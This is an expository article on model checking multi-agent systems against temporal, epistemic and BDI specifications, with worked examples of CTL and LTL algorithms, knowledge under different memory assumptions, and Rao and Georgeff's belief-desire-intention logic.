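# Model checking multi-agent systems against specifications of time, knowledge, belief and intention

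## Temporal logic, model checking and the mental states of agents

Model checking automatically decides whether every behaviour of a finite system meets a specification. An engineer supplies a description of the system and a formula that expresses the specification. A program then searches all the system's states and either confirms the formula or prints a behaviour that breaks it. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) trace the method to the early 1980s, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France proposed it independently. Until then, people had mostly verified programs by writing proofs by hand, which was too hard for large programs. Hardware companies now use model checking routinely.

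Standard model checkers accept formulas about time, which state what happens next, eventually or always. For a multi-agent system, in which several autonomous components (the agents) act in the same environment, we may also want to specify how the agents' behaviour should depend on what they know, believe or intend. For example, a train should enter a tunnel only if it knows that the tunnel is empty, and a delivery robot that believes a door is locked should stop intending to go through it. Researchers have found several ways to check such specifications. These methods do not all give "knows" or "believes" the same meaning, but they all draw on two older bodies of work, temporal model checking and the logic of knowledge.

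### Transition systems, runs and formulas about time

A model checker works on a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, a relation that specifies which states can follow which, and a label on each state that lists the facts true there. One or more of the states are initial. Every state has at least one successor, so a system that has halted repeats its last state. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the relation at every step.

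Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides, and it can stand in any of three positions around a loop. In their version the carriage can move either way or stay put. Take a simpler one, where it moves clockwise or stays put:

| State | Fact true there | States that can follow |
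| --- | --- | --- |
| q0 (initial) | pos0 | q0, q1 |
| q1 | pos1 | q1, q2 |
| q2 | pos2 | q2, q0 |

Even this system has infinitely many runs. In one, the carriage cycles through q0, q1 and q2 in that order forever, and in another it never leaves q0.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs that run side by side and may never terminate, which older proof methods handled badly. LTL adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

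- X p: p holds in the next state.
- F p: p holds now or at some later point ("eventually").
- G p: p holds now and at every later point ("always").
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every point before it ("until").

On the circling run, F pos2 is true, and so is G F pos2, "the carriage keeps coming back to position 2". F G pos0, "from some point on the carriage stays at position 0", is false on this run. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do, so the carriage system does not satisfy F pos2, which is false on the run that never leaves q0.

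Computation tree logic, or CTL, describes the possible futures that branch from a state. Each temporal operator is preceded by a quantifier, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). At q0, EF pos2 is true because the carriage can reach position 2, and AF pos2 is false because it may never do so. Quantifiers can be nested. AG EF pos0 means that the carriage can get back to position 0 from any state it reaches, which is true in the example. Clarke and colleagues give the same pattern, "the system can always be restarted", as something LTL cannot express. An LTL formula applies to every run alike, so it cannot describe a possibility that some runs never take. Some LTL formulas, such as F G pos0, have no CTL equivalent. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL.

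### Checking CTL by labelling states

The standard algorithm for CTL breaks the formula into its subformulas and works from the smallest to the largest, marking each state with the subformulas true in it. When it reaches a compound formula, it has already marked the states where each part is true, so it can evaluate "and", "or" and "not" directly from those marks. For EX p, it marks every state that has a successor marked p.

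The algorithm handles the other operators by repetition. For example, a state satisfies EF pos2 if pos2 is true there or if some successor satisfies EF pos2. This condition refers to itself, so the algorithm applies it in rounds, starting from the empty set and adding the states that qualify given what the set already contains. The first round adds q2. The second adds q1, which has q2 as a successor, and the third adds q0. A fourth round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops with all three states marked.

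For AF pos2, a state qualifies only if *all* its successors are in the set. The first round again adds q2. In the second round, q1 is not added because its successors are q2 and q1 itself, and q1 is not in the set. q0 is not added either, so the procedure halts with only q2 in the set. The initial state is not in the set, so the system does not satisfy the formula.

These sets are least fixpoints, the smallest sets that the rule leaves unchanged. For "always", the algorithm instead starts with all states and removes those that fail. For EG ¬pos2 ("on some path the carriage never visits position 2"), it removes q2 immediately and keeps q0 and q1, since each can be its own successor. These are exactly the states where AF pos2 failed, because EG ¬pos2 is the negation of AF pos2.

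The procedure must stop, because the sets only grow (or only shrink) and the system is finite. Clarke and Emerson's first version took time proportional to the length of the formula and the square of the system's size. A later version is linear in both the formula's length and the system's size.

A system of n components with m states each can have m^n global states. This is called the state explosion problem. Listing states one by one works for about a million of them. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could instead store sets of states as Boolean functions. Suppose two bits encode the carriage's position, with 00 for q0, 01 for q1 and 10 for q2. The set containing q0 and q1 is then the condition "the first bit is 0". A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a compact graph for such a function. It tests the bits in a fixed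 order and stores identical parts of the graph only once. The labelling algorithm still works, but each round now operates on whole diagrams. According to Clarke and colleagues, this made it possible to verify systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised the figure to more than 10^120. These systems had a lot of regularity. A bad ordering of the bits can make a diagram enormous, and some functions, such as the middle output bit of a multiplier, have enormous diagrams under every ordering.

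### Checking LTL by searching for a bad run

An LTL formula is about whole runs, so marking states with its subformulas does not work directly. The usual method looks for a single run that violates the formula:

1. Negate the formula.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the negation is true. It is a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels along an infinite run and accepts if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.
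3. Combine the automaton with the system. A state of this product is a pair, one system state and one automaton state, and each step moves both together.
4. Search the product for a cycle that contains an accepting state and that some path from the start can reach. If there is none, every run satisfies the original formula.

Suppose the specification is G(pos1 → F pos2), which means that whenever the carriage is at position 1, it eventually gets to position 2. A run violates this if the carriage visits position 1 at some point and is never at position 2 from then on. An automaton that accepts such runs needs two states, W and T. It starts in W, where it can read any input. When it reads pos1, it can either stay in W or move to T, which is accepting. In T it can continue only as long as pos2 is false.

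The product has at most six pairs, and the search can reach five. From (q0, W) it goes to (q1, W). The automaton then reads pos1 and moves nondeterministically to T while the carriage stays where it is, which gives the pair (q1, T). This pair can follow itself, and the resulting cycle gives the violating run, in which the carriage moves from position 0 to position 1 and stays there forever. The pair (q2, T) is a dead end because the automaton has no move from T when it reads pos2.

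The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so checking takes time that is linear in the size of the system but exponential in the length of the formula. Clarke and colleagues think this may be tolerable, since formulas are usually short and systems large.

### What SPIN and SMV take in, and what comes out

SPIN, developed by Gerard Holzmann, uses the automaton method. It takes an LTL formula and a program written in Promela, a modelling language with processes, variables of bounded range and message channels. SPIN constructs the product "on the fly", generating pairs only as the search reaches them, so it can find a violation long before it has built the whole product. When two processes take steps that do not affect each other, and the order of those steps does not affect whether the formula holds, SPIN explores only one order.

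McMillan's tool SMV takes a list of variables with finite ranges, their possible initial values, and rules for their next values. It checks this description against a specification written as a CTL formula by applying the labelling algorithm to BDDs. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) lists SMV and its successor NuSMV as tools for both CTL and LTL.

When a specification fails, the user of either tool usually gets a counterexample, which is a sequence of states with the values of the variables at each step. A finite path to a bad state is enough to refute a specification that something bad never happens. Refuting a specification that something good eventually happens takes an infinite path, which the tool gives as a path ending in a loop, like the carriage stuck at position 1. A false formula of the form EF p has no such counterexample, because a single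 run cannot show that *no* path reaches p. Clarke writes in his part of the Turing lecture that some people use model checking only for the counterexamples. The first checker he and Emerson built did not produce any; Michael Browne added the feature to a successor in 1984.

### Local states and mental operators

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Jamroga and Penczek treat it as a metaphor, a way of seeing a system and talking about it. A simple definition is enough for model checking: an agent is a component with a local state, the part of the global state that it can observe or store. In the carriage example, robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, so it has the same local state in q0 and q2. Robot 2 perceives only the texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1, so it has the same local state in q0 and q1.

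This is enough to say what each robot knows. A mental operator is a symbol put in front of a formula to express an agent's attitude to it: K for knowledge, B for belief, D for desire, I for intention. Each agent has, for each attitude, an accessibility relation, which links a state to the alternatives that count for that attitude. The general rule, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, is the same in every case. "Agent a believes p" is true in a state s when p is true in every state that a's belief relation links to s. In symbols, for knowledge:

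M, s ⊨ Kₐ p if and only if M, t ⊨ p for every t accessible to a from s

where M is the whole model and ⊨ stands for "makes true".

At q0, robot 1's alternatives are q0 and q2. The carriage is not at position 1 in either of them, so K₁ ¬pos1 is true. K₁ pos0 is false, because of q2. Operators nest, too. Robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows whether the carriage is at position 2, because in every state the texture settles that question for robot 2. And they mix with the temporal operators: AG(pos1 → K₁ pos1) is true of the example, since position 1 has a colour of its own, while AG(pos2 → K₁ pos2) is false. (A robot that remembered the colours it had seen before would sometimes know more, which is one reason why the same formula can get different verdicts.)

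Nesting also explains why a model has to contain states that an agent can rule out. In *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of their 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues describe two players who each receive one card from a pack containing A, B and C. Player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 knows that she does not hold B, but she considers it possible that player 2 holds C, in which case player 2 could not rule out that player 1 holds B. Without the deal in which player 1 holds B and player 2 holds C, the model would give wrong answers about what player 1 knows of player 2's knowledge.

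On the usual account, an agent can believe something false but can know only what is true. The online text *Epistemic Logic* describes this principle about knowledge as "virtually universally accepted". The knowledge relation must therefore include every state among its own alternatives. Relations that come from local states satisfy this automatically, since any state has the same local state as itself. The belief relation need not meet this requirement. If robot 1 takes every patch of the shared colour to be the one at position 0, then its belief relation leads from q2 to q0 only, and at q2 it wrongly believes that the carriage is at position 0. Logicians normally still require each state to have at least one alternative, because otherwise "p is true in every alternative" would hold for every p, and the agent would believe contradictions.

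Under this rule, an agent knows or believes every logical consequence of what it knows or believes, because if p is true in all of the agent's alternatives, so is everything that follows from p. No real reasoner does this, so the operators describe either an idealised agent or the information that an agent's state carries, whether or not the agent could extract it.

Specifications of groups often need common knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *A Model for Knowledge* proves that p is common knowledge in a state exactly when p is true in every state reachable by a chain of links, where each link may belong to any member of the group, so checking it does not take infinitely many tests. Suppose the carriage is at position 1. Both robots know that it is not at position 2, but this is not common knowledge between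 them. Robot 2 cannot exclude q0, and in q0 robot 1 could not exclude q2, so a chain of two links leads to a state where the carriage is at position 2.

### Checking a model instead of proving theorems

For a long time the logic of knowledge and the algorithms for model checking had little to do with each other. The standard approach in artificial intelligence stored an agent's knowledge as a collection of formulas, and counted the agent as knowing whatever a theorem prover could derive from them. In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving*, a self-described manifesto, Halpern and Vardi (1991) argued for representing the knowledge by a model and checking whether the formula in question is true in it. One advantage is lower computational complexity. A theorem prover must show that a formula holds in every model of the axioms, which is a PSPACE-complete problem for the knowledge of two or more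 agents, while evaluating the formula in one given finite model takes polynomial time. Another advantage is that a model doesn't need separate axioms for what agents do not know. In the carriage model, robot 1's ignorance at q0 follows from q2 being among the alternatives. A model-checking result covers only the system in the model, whereas a theorem covers every system that meets the axioms, but this matters little to an engineer with one particular system to verify.

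Researchers took most of a decade to apply the suggestion to multi-agent systems. Lomuscio and Penczek report that few were interested in using theorem proving for logics of knowledge to verify concrete systems, partly because of its complexity. The first work they know of on model checking against specifications of time and knowledge is from 1999, when Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov worked out how hard the problem is for agents that remember everything they have observed.

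## Why a temporal checker cannot evaluate knowledge or belief as it stands

*Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance* (Ezekiel and Lomuscio, 2009) lists SPIN, SMV and NuSMV as tools that take temporal formulas, and MCMAS, Verics and MCK as tools that also take formulas about knowledge. Adding the symbol K to SPIN's input language would not enable it to evaluate formulas about knowledge, because whether an agent knows something depends on states that a temporal search from the same state never visits, and on how much of the past the agent remembers. A system with six states is enough to show both dependencies.

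### Two runs and one visible bit

The system has two initial states and makes no choices after the start. Run 1 is s0, s1, then s2 forever. Run 2 is t0, t1, then t2 forever. Agent a sees only the bit o. The fact p means that the system took run 1, and q means that it has reached the state where it will stay.

| State | o | Facts true there | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 (initial) | 0 | p | s1 |
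| s1 | 1 | p | s2 |
| s2 | 0 | p, q | s2 |
| t0 (initial) | 0 | none | t1 |
| t1 | 0 | none | t2 |
| t2 | 0 | q | t2 |

Kₐ p is true when p holds in every alternative that a's local state leaves open. The table does not settle what that local state contains, because it lists what a sees and not what a stores. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) defines three kinds of local state for the same finite model. Write O(m) for a's observation at time m, so that on run 1 O(0) = 0, O(1) = 1 and O(2) = 0. At time m, a's local state is:

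- O(m) under the observational reading, where a has only what it sees now;
- (m, O(m)) under the clock reading, where a also knows how many steps have passed;
- the sequence O(0), O(1), …, O(m) under the perfect-recall reading, where a remembers everything it has seen.

When the system first arrives at s2, the verdicts are:

| Reading | Local state of a | Alternatives | Kₐ p | Kₐ q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
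| Observational | 0 | s0, s2, t0, t1, t2 | false | false |
| Clock | (2, 0) | s2, t2 | false | true |
| Perfect recall | 0, 1, 0 | s2 | true | true |

Under the observational reading, a sees a 0, as it would in every state except s1. Some of those states lack p and some lack q, so a knows neither. Under the clock reading, a also knows the time, so it considers possible only the two states that the system can be in after two steps. Both satisfy q, but t2 does not satisfy p, so a knows q but not p. With perfect recall, a also remembers seeing a 1 at time 1, and it can rule out run 2 because that run never produces a 1 then.

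At s1 the three readings agree. The bit is 1 in no other state, so Kₐ p is true. Under the observational and clock readings, then, a finds out at s1 which run it is on and has lost that knowledge one step later. The specification AG(Kₐ p → AG Kₐ p), "once a knows p, it always knows p", is false under those readings and true under perfect recall. Perfect recall guarantees this for any fact that, like p, stays true once it is true on a run. If two histories look the same to a now, they also looked the same one step ago, so every alternative a has now continues one it had before. (Facts that change are another matter. At s1 a knows that q is false, and at s2 it cannot know this, because q has become true.)

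On run 2 the bit never changes, but a can still learn from it if a can count steps. Under the clock reading, Kₐ ¬p is true at t1, because run 1 would have shown a 1 after one step. At t2 a no longer knows this, whereas under synchronous perfect recall it still does. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) also defines asynchronous perfect recall, in which an agent's record gets a new entry only when its observation changes. On run 2 the record then stays a single 0, as in s0, so a never learns which run it is on. On run 1 the record 0, 1, 0 still identifies s2, so both verdicts in the last row of the table stand.

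Each row of that table gives agent a more information than the row above it, which can only remove alternatives. So if p does not itself mention knowledge, an agent that knows p under the observational reading also knows it under the clock reading, and an agent that knows it under the clock reading also knows it under synchronous perfect recall. Ignorance carries over in the opposite direction. "a does not know p" is true at s2 under the observational reading and false under perfect recall, so a secrecy check that assumes a forgetful observer does not rule out leaks to an eavesdropper who keeps a log. MCMAS implements the observational reading, while MCK lets the user choose how to build local states. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) recommends perfect recall for analyses of security or of the optimal use of information. The readings also differ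 greatly in how much computation they take to check.

### Deleting a run

Agent a does not know p at s0 under any reading, because p is false at t0, which looks the same to a and occurs at the same time. Agent a cannot know p at t0 either, because p is false there. The formula ¬Kₐ p is therefore true at both initial states.

No LTL or CTL formula over o, p and q expresses this initial ignorance. If some formula φ did, then in every system with these facts, φ would hold at all initial states exactly when ¬Kₐ p does. So φ would hold in the six-state system. Deleting run 2 leaves s0, s1 and s2.

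1. If φ is an LTL formula, it held on every run of the larger system. Run 1 is one of those runs, so φ holds in the smaller system.
2. If φ is a CTL formula, its truth at s0 depends only on s0 and the states that can follow it. The deletion did not touch any of these, so φ still holds at s0, which is now the only initial state.
3. But p is now true in every state. Under all three readings a knows p at s0, and ¬Kₐ p is false.

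So φ gives the wrong verdict in the smaller system, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof rules out a temporal formula that matches ¬Kₐ p in every system, but one may match it in a particular system. With both runs present, under the observational or clock reading, a knows p only at s1, so ¬o is true in exactly the same states as ¬Kₐ p. After the deletion, a knows p everywhere but ¬o is still true in s0, so the two formulas no longer match.

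A user could also establish this fact indirectly by checking the formula ¬o → p. It fails in the six-state system because of t0, which shows that a's initial observation is compatible with p being false. But a's ignorance is then the result of a check rather than a formula, so the user cannot put it inside a longer specification such as "a does not know p until o becomes 1".

The CTL half of the proof needs two separate initial states. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* shows how to avoid them by adding an artificial initial state with a step to each of the original ones. A CTL formula evaluated at this new state can refer to both runs. For example, EX(¬o ∧ ¬p) is true there before the deletion and false after it. With more EX operators, a CTL formula can compare the runs at any fixed depth, but a second small construction shows that CTL still cannot express that a remains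 ignorant at *every* depth.

Suppose agent a can observe only the passing of steps. The root has two successors, and each starts a branch that never splits again. On the left branch, p is true for the first n steps and false from then on. On the right branch, p is false for the first m steps and true from then on. If n = m, p is true on exactly one branch at each step, so a never knows whether p is true. If n and m differ, a knows whether p is true at the steps where the branches agree on p.

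Suppose a CTL formula with k subformulas expressed "a never knows whether p". Its truth at the root depends only on the facts at the root and on which subformulas hold at the two successors, which is why the labelling algorithm works. At most 2^k combinations of subformulas can hold at the left successor, so two left branches with different values of n must give the same combination. Combining each of these left branches with the right branch that matches the first gives two systems. The formula has the same truth value in both, but a is permanently ignorant in only one, so the formula cannot express "a never knows whether p".

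Alur, Černý and Zdancewic prove a stronger result in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*. They call a fact secret if the observer can never conclude either that it is true or that it is false, and they show that the μ-calculus cannot express this in general. Both CTL and CTL* translate into the μ-calculus, a logic with explicit fixpoints, so a more powerful temporal language would not have helped.

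The deletion argument matters in practice because engineers often develop a system by refinement, starting from a permissive specification and removing behaviours until they have an implementation. As Alur and colleagues point out, this preserves every LTL property but can reveal a secret, because a removed behaviour may have been the one that kept the observer uncertain. Tools that skip runs to save time, as SPIN does with different orderings of independent steps, carry a similar risk, because a skipped run could be an alternative that some agent cannot rule out.

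### What a temporal tool lacks

The operator K refers to states outside the current run and outside the tree of futures that grows from the current state. Jamroga and Penczek's clause for LTL with knowledge, which uses the observational reading, makes this explicit: Kₐ p holds at a state if p holds at every position of every path where a's observation is the same. From s2 this leads back in time to s0 and across to run 2. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, note that LTL and CTL* have no means of relating one path to another. (A later family of logics adds operators that compare runs directly.)

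Two short programs from Alur and colleagues show that what an observer knows can depend on runs that did not happen. Program A reads a hidden input x, sets y to 0, copies x into z and sends z. Program B is the same except that it copies y into z. If the input is 0, both programs set their variables to the same values and send 0. An observer who knows which program is running and sees the 0 can conclude that x = 0 if it is A, but not if it is B, because B would also have sent 0 if the input had been 1. An LTL formula about the variables and the message has the same value on both runs, even though the observer knows x only with program A.

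A temporal tool also has only one relation between states, while a multi-agent system needs several. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005) trace the difficulty to this in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*. They write that traditional tools assume the model is "simply" a temporal model, while agents also need relations for knowledge, belief and intention. Merging these relations with the transitions would give wrong answers about time. For example, AG p is true at s0 because run 1 never leaves the s-states. The link from s0 to t0 means only that a cannot tell the two apart. If it counted as a step, the system could apparently jump to run 2, and AG p would be false. Pecheur and Raimondi (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Logics with Actions*, therefore label the links and use a version of CTL in which each path quantifier names the labels its paths may follow. Temporal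 operators follow only links labelled as time steps, and Kₐ p becomes, roughly, "p holds in every state reached by one link labelled a".

That translation is rough because it ignores reachability. For purely temporal specifications, unreachable states don't matter, because a search forward from the initial states never reaches them. But a link for knowledge can lead from a reachable state to an unreachable one. Suppose an engineer describes the six-state system in SMV with three variables: the run (1 or 2), the step (0, 1 or 2) and the bit o. These have twelve combinations of values, but only six occur. One of the combinations that never occurs is run 2 at step 1 with o = 1. Agent a cannot distinguish this state from s1, so if the tool counted it as an alternative, Kₐ p would be false at s1 instead of true.

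Busard and Pecheur (2012) explain in *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* that the restriction to reachable states models the agent's knowledge of how the whole system can behave. They enforce it by adding a label for steps backwards in time and counting a state as an alternative only if some backward path from it ends in an initial state. A tool that generates states as it searches, such as SPIN, can therefore refute Kₐ p as soon as it finds one reachable alternative where p is false, but can confirm Kₐ p only after it has found all the reachable alternatives.

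Belief and intention raise a different problem, since a transition system may not contain the information needed to evaluate them. Once someone has specified what each agent sees and remembers, the tool can compute the knowledge relation, but that specification does not determine the belief relation. If a is convinced that the system always takes run 2, its belief relation leads from every state to t-states only, and a wrongly believes ¬p at s0. If a trusts its bit and remembers it, a may have quite different beliefs in the same six states. Requiring only that each state has at least one alternative leaves 63 possible sets of alternatives per state, and so 63^6, about 62 billion, belief relations for this small system. The table also doesn't specify which outcome a is trying to bring about.

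The relations must therefore come from the modeller or from the agent's program. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if it has an interpretation in a concrete computational model, and argues that without one we cannot take the theory to express properties of real multi-agent systems. Knowledge computed from local states is grounded in this sense, but a belief relation that a modeller draws by hand is grounded only if it corresponds to something in the actual agent. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, find problems with defining attitudes by accessibility relations, even when those come from local states, and argue for a syntactic treatment. If a program stores its beliefs as formulas, a syntactic account can make "a believes p" true when p is one of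 them. The agent then need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and a checker can look up p among the stored formulas instead of following accessibility relations.

Finally, a single run may not explain why a specification failed. Under the clock reading, AG((p ∧ q) → Kₐ p) fails at s2. A standard tool would print only the run s0, s1, s2, where p is true throughout. To explain the failure, it would also have to print t0, t1, t2, the run that agent a cannot exclude.

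In a larger example from Busard and Pecheur, Alice picks a number between 10 and 100, and Bob has to determine whether it is prime by asking whether particular numbers divide it. The specification is that Bob always eventually knows the answer, and it fails if he may ask only three questions. In their counterexample, Alice has picked 19, and Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5 and hears "no" each time. To show that he still doesn't know, the counterexample needs two further states for every state on the main path that Bob cannot distinguish from it, one where the number is prime and one where it is not (such as 49 after the third answer). Each of these also needs a path from an initial state to show that it is reachable. Busard and Pecheur extended NuSMV to produce such branching counterexamples and built a viewer for browsing them. In the worst case, the size of a counterexample is exponential in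 the length of the formula.

Even a branching counterexample does not always help. If a specification such as "a never knows p" fails, the user needs evidence that a does know p at some point. A path to that point is not enough, because it does not show that p is true in every alternative a has there.

### Reusing a temporal checker

None of this makes temporal checkers useless for agents. For one fixed finite model, a separate program can compute where Kₐ p is true and add the result as a label. In the six-state system under the observational reading, it would put a new fact k on s1 and on no other state. SMV can then check AG(k → p), or any other temporal formula that contains k, without any notion of knowledge. (A related method has the user supply facts about the agent's local state that stand in for knowledge.)

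Such labels are valid only for the model they were computed from. Once run 2 is removed, k should label every remaining state, and unless the labels are recomputed, the tool will give wrong verdicts without warning. Formulas that mix time and knowledge also need several passes. To evaluate AG Kₐ EF q, the temporal procedure first finds the states that satisfy EF q, the separate program then finds the states where a knows that EF q holds, and the temporal procedure finally evaluates AG on the result.

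In some models one label per state is not enough. Suppose run 1 also has a state s1′ as an alternative to s1, with the same facts but o = 0, so that s0 can lead to either and both lead to s2. Under perfect recall, a arrives at s2 with the record 0, 1, 0 or the record 0, 0, 0. It knows p with the first record but not with the second, because run 2 also produces the second. Neither value of k is therefore right for s2. Before s2 can be labelled, the model needs a separate copy of it for each record.

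Developers have handled the missing parts in more than one way. Pecheur and Raimondi tried translating the labelled links into an ordinary state-based model, which an existing checker can process, and also tried adding operators for labelled links to the checker. Raimondi, Lomuscio and Pecheur used an extended version of NuSMV in *Automatic Verification of Knowledge and Time with NuSMV*. Raimondi and Lomuscio's algorithm keeps the standard CTL procedures for the temporal operators and adds a separate procedure for K. Lomuscio and Penczek conclude in *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of such methods, that checking time and knowledge together is very often no harder than checking time alone, but that most existing algorithms need extending to do it.

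## Belief, desire and intention as links between branching worlds

An agent's local states determine what it knows, but not what it believes or intends, so the modeller has to add accessibility relations for belief and intention. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute proposed the best-known way of doing this in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), where they set out to formalise the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. Bratman had argued that an intention cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, because it is a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. Their logic therefore gives intention its own accessibility relation, alongside those for belief and desire. A BDI agent is one designed around these three attitudes.

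### Worlds that are trees

Unlike the accessibility relations described so far, which lead from one state to others, Rao and Georgeff's lead from one world to others. Each world is an entire tree of time points with a single past and a branching future. The branches within a tree are the options still open, while separate trees represent what the agent is unsure about.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel through a door and does not know whether the door is locked. Its beliefs allow two worlds. In the world where the door is unlocked, some branches lead through it and others do not, since the robot can also turn back. In the world where the door is locked, no branch leads through.

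A formula is true or false in a model M at a world w and a time point t:

- M, w, t ⊨ p, for a basic fact p, if and only if the label of t in w contains p.
- M, w, t ⊨ EF φ if and only if some path of w starting at t reaches a time point t′ with M, w, t′ ⊨ φ. The other temporal operators also follow paths of w.
- M, w, t ⊨ B φ if and only if M, v, t ⊨ φ for every world v that the belief relation links to w at t.
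- D φ and I φ have the same clause as B φ, with the desire relation and the intention relation.

Temporal operators thus move through time within one world, while mental operators move between worlds at a fixed time. Each relation is a set of triples (w, t, v), so w can have different links at different time points, which is how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions change. Before the robot reaches the door, both worlds are linked, so it believes neither that it can get through nor that it cannot. After it tries the handle and finds it stuck, only the second world is linked, so B ¬EF through is true.

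These clauses alone would let an agent intend something it believes impossible. Rao and Georgeff exclude this with a condition called strong realism. Every belief world must contain a desire world, which is a copy of its tree with some branches possibly pruned, and every desire world must contain an intention world in the same way. (Their 1991 paper uses goals in place of desires. Goals are desires that the agent has chosen and that do not conflict.) Pruning never adds branches, so if p is reachable in every intention world, it is also reachable in every belief world. Therefore I EF p implies B EF p.

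An earlier theory by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque required every goal world to be a belief world, so agents had to adopt as a goal whatever they believed to be inevitable. Strong realism allows extra desire and intention worlds that match no belief world. A patient can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts without intending the pain, because the filling can be painless in one of her intention worlds. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, later counted twelve systems that differ in how the three sets of worlds relate, and saw no reason for any one of them to be right for all agents.

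### When an agent may drop an intention

The logic contains both time and intention, so it can express how long an agent holds on to a plan. Rao and Georgeff define three strategies for an agent that intends p to come about on every path. Their formulas use a weak "until", written W here. The formula x W y means x holds until y does, or forever if y never does.

- Blind commitment: I AF p → A(I AF p W B p). The agent keeps the intention until it believes that p is true.
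- Single-minded commitment: I AF p → A(I AF p W (B p ∨ ¬B EF p)). It may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that p is possible.
- Open-minded commitment: I AF p → A(I AF p W (B p ∨ ¬D EF p)). It may also drop the intention when p is no longer something it wants to keep possible.

Let p mean that the parcel is through the door. The formula for single-minded commitment allows a robot that finds the door locked to give up, but does not require it to, because "until" puts no condition on what happens afterwards. Strong realism does require it. Intending p on every path includes intending it on some path, which implies believing it possible, so the robot must drop the intention when it loses the belief. Oddly, the same reasoning means that a blindly committed robot, which must keep its intention, must also keep believing that it can get through, even if it tries the handle and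 finds the door locked. Rao and Georgeff accept this in 1995, when they describe such an agent as one that refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments.

Rao and Georgeff add an axiom against procrastination, under which an agent eventually drops every intention. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so under this axiom it must eventually believe that. If its beliefs are also always true, it does succeed. This result supports the theory less than it seems to because, as Rao and Georgeff point out, the proof never uses their axiom that intentions lead to actions. The result therefore holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

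The formula A(x W y) can be rewritten as ¬E(¬y U (¬x ∧ ¬y)), so all three commitment strategies can be expressed as formulas of CTL extended with B, D and I. A model checker can then test whether a given model follows one of them.

### The 1993 results and the μ-calculus

Two years after introducing the semantics, Rao and Georgeff (1993) studied how to check such models automatically in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems*. They found that checking takes linear time for one of their logics and polynomial time for another, and called this encouraging for practical verification. However, according to *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020), the polynomial algorithm requires each world to have only finitely many time points. That is enough for a decision that ends after a few moves, but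 it is a serious limitation for a controller or a household robot that is supposed to run indefinitely.

Drawing on the theory of concurrent programs, Schild proved in 2000 that the basic theory, with all of CTL* as its temporal part, can be embedded in the μ-calculus, a logic with explicit fixpoints. The embedding treats each pair of a world and a time point as a single state. States have four kinds of labelled links, one for time steps and one for each attitude, and the μ-calculus can quantify over links with a given label. B φ becomes "every belief link leads to a state where φ is true". EF φ becomes its usual least fixpoint, which follows only the time links. To evaluate B EF through, a checker computes that fixpoint and then finds the states whose belief links all lead into it, which requires no special procedure for belief.

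Any μ-calculus checker that accepts several labelled relations can therefore check these formulas, as long as someone supplies the graph. The translation is short for formulas built on CTL but may be long for those built on CTL*, because Dam's (1994) direct embedding of CTL* in the μ-calculus is doubly exponential in the worst case.

The graph also has to be finite, which is harder to achieve than for time alone. An infinite tree usually comes from a finite transition system, and a temporal checker works on that system, treating all visits to a state as the same. But the belief relation may depend on how the agent got there. A robot standing in the hall after hearing the doorbell has different beliefs from one that heard nothing, and merging the two time points would lose that difference.

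### The robot and the beer

La Torre and Parlato solve this by describing each relation with a finite automaton. Their example, adapted from Rao and Georgeff, is a robot that can fetch a beer from the refrigerator and open the front door. From the hall it can go to either place, and it can also go directly between them. From the refrigerator it returns with or without a beer. At the front door, it opens the door and goes back. The doorbell can ring at any time. The transition system has three states (hall, refrigerator, door), and a time point is a sequence of actions and rings.

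The robot is uncertain whether there is beer in the refrigerator and whether a person is at the door. Each of the four combinations has its own copy of the transition system, and each copy is one world. The labels for beer and person never change within a world.

An automaton then reads the sequence of events so far, and the state in which it stops determines which worlds are linked:

| What has happened | Worlds linked by belief | What the robot believes |
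| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing informative | all four | nothing about beer or person |
| The bell has rung since the door was last opened | beer and person; person only | a person is at the door |
| The robot has returned without beer | person only; neither | there is no beer |
| Both | person only | a person is at the door and there is no beer |

Opening the door returns the robot to having no belief about a visitor. Its belief that the beer has run out is permanent because the model contains no deliveries. The automaton has twelve states because it records both the robot's position and which row of the table applies.

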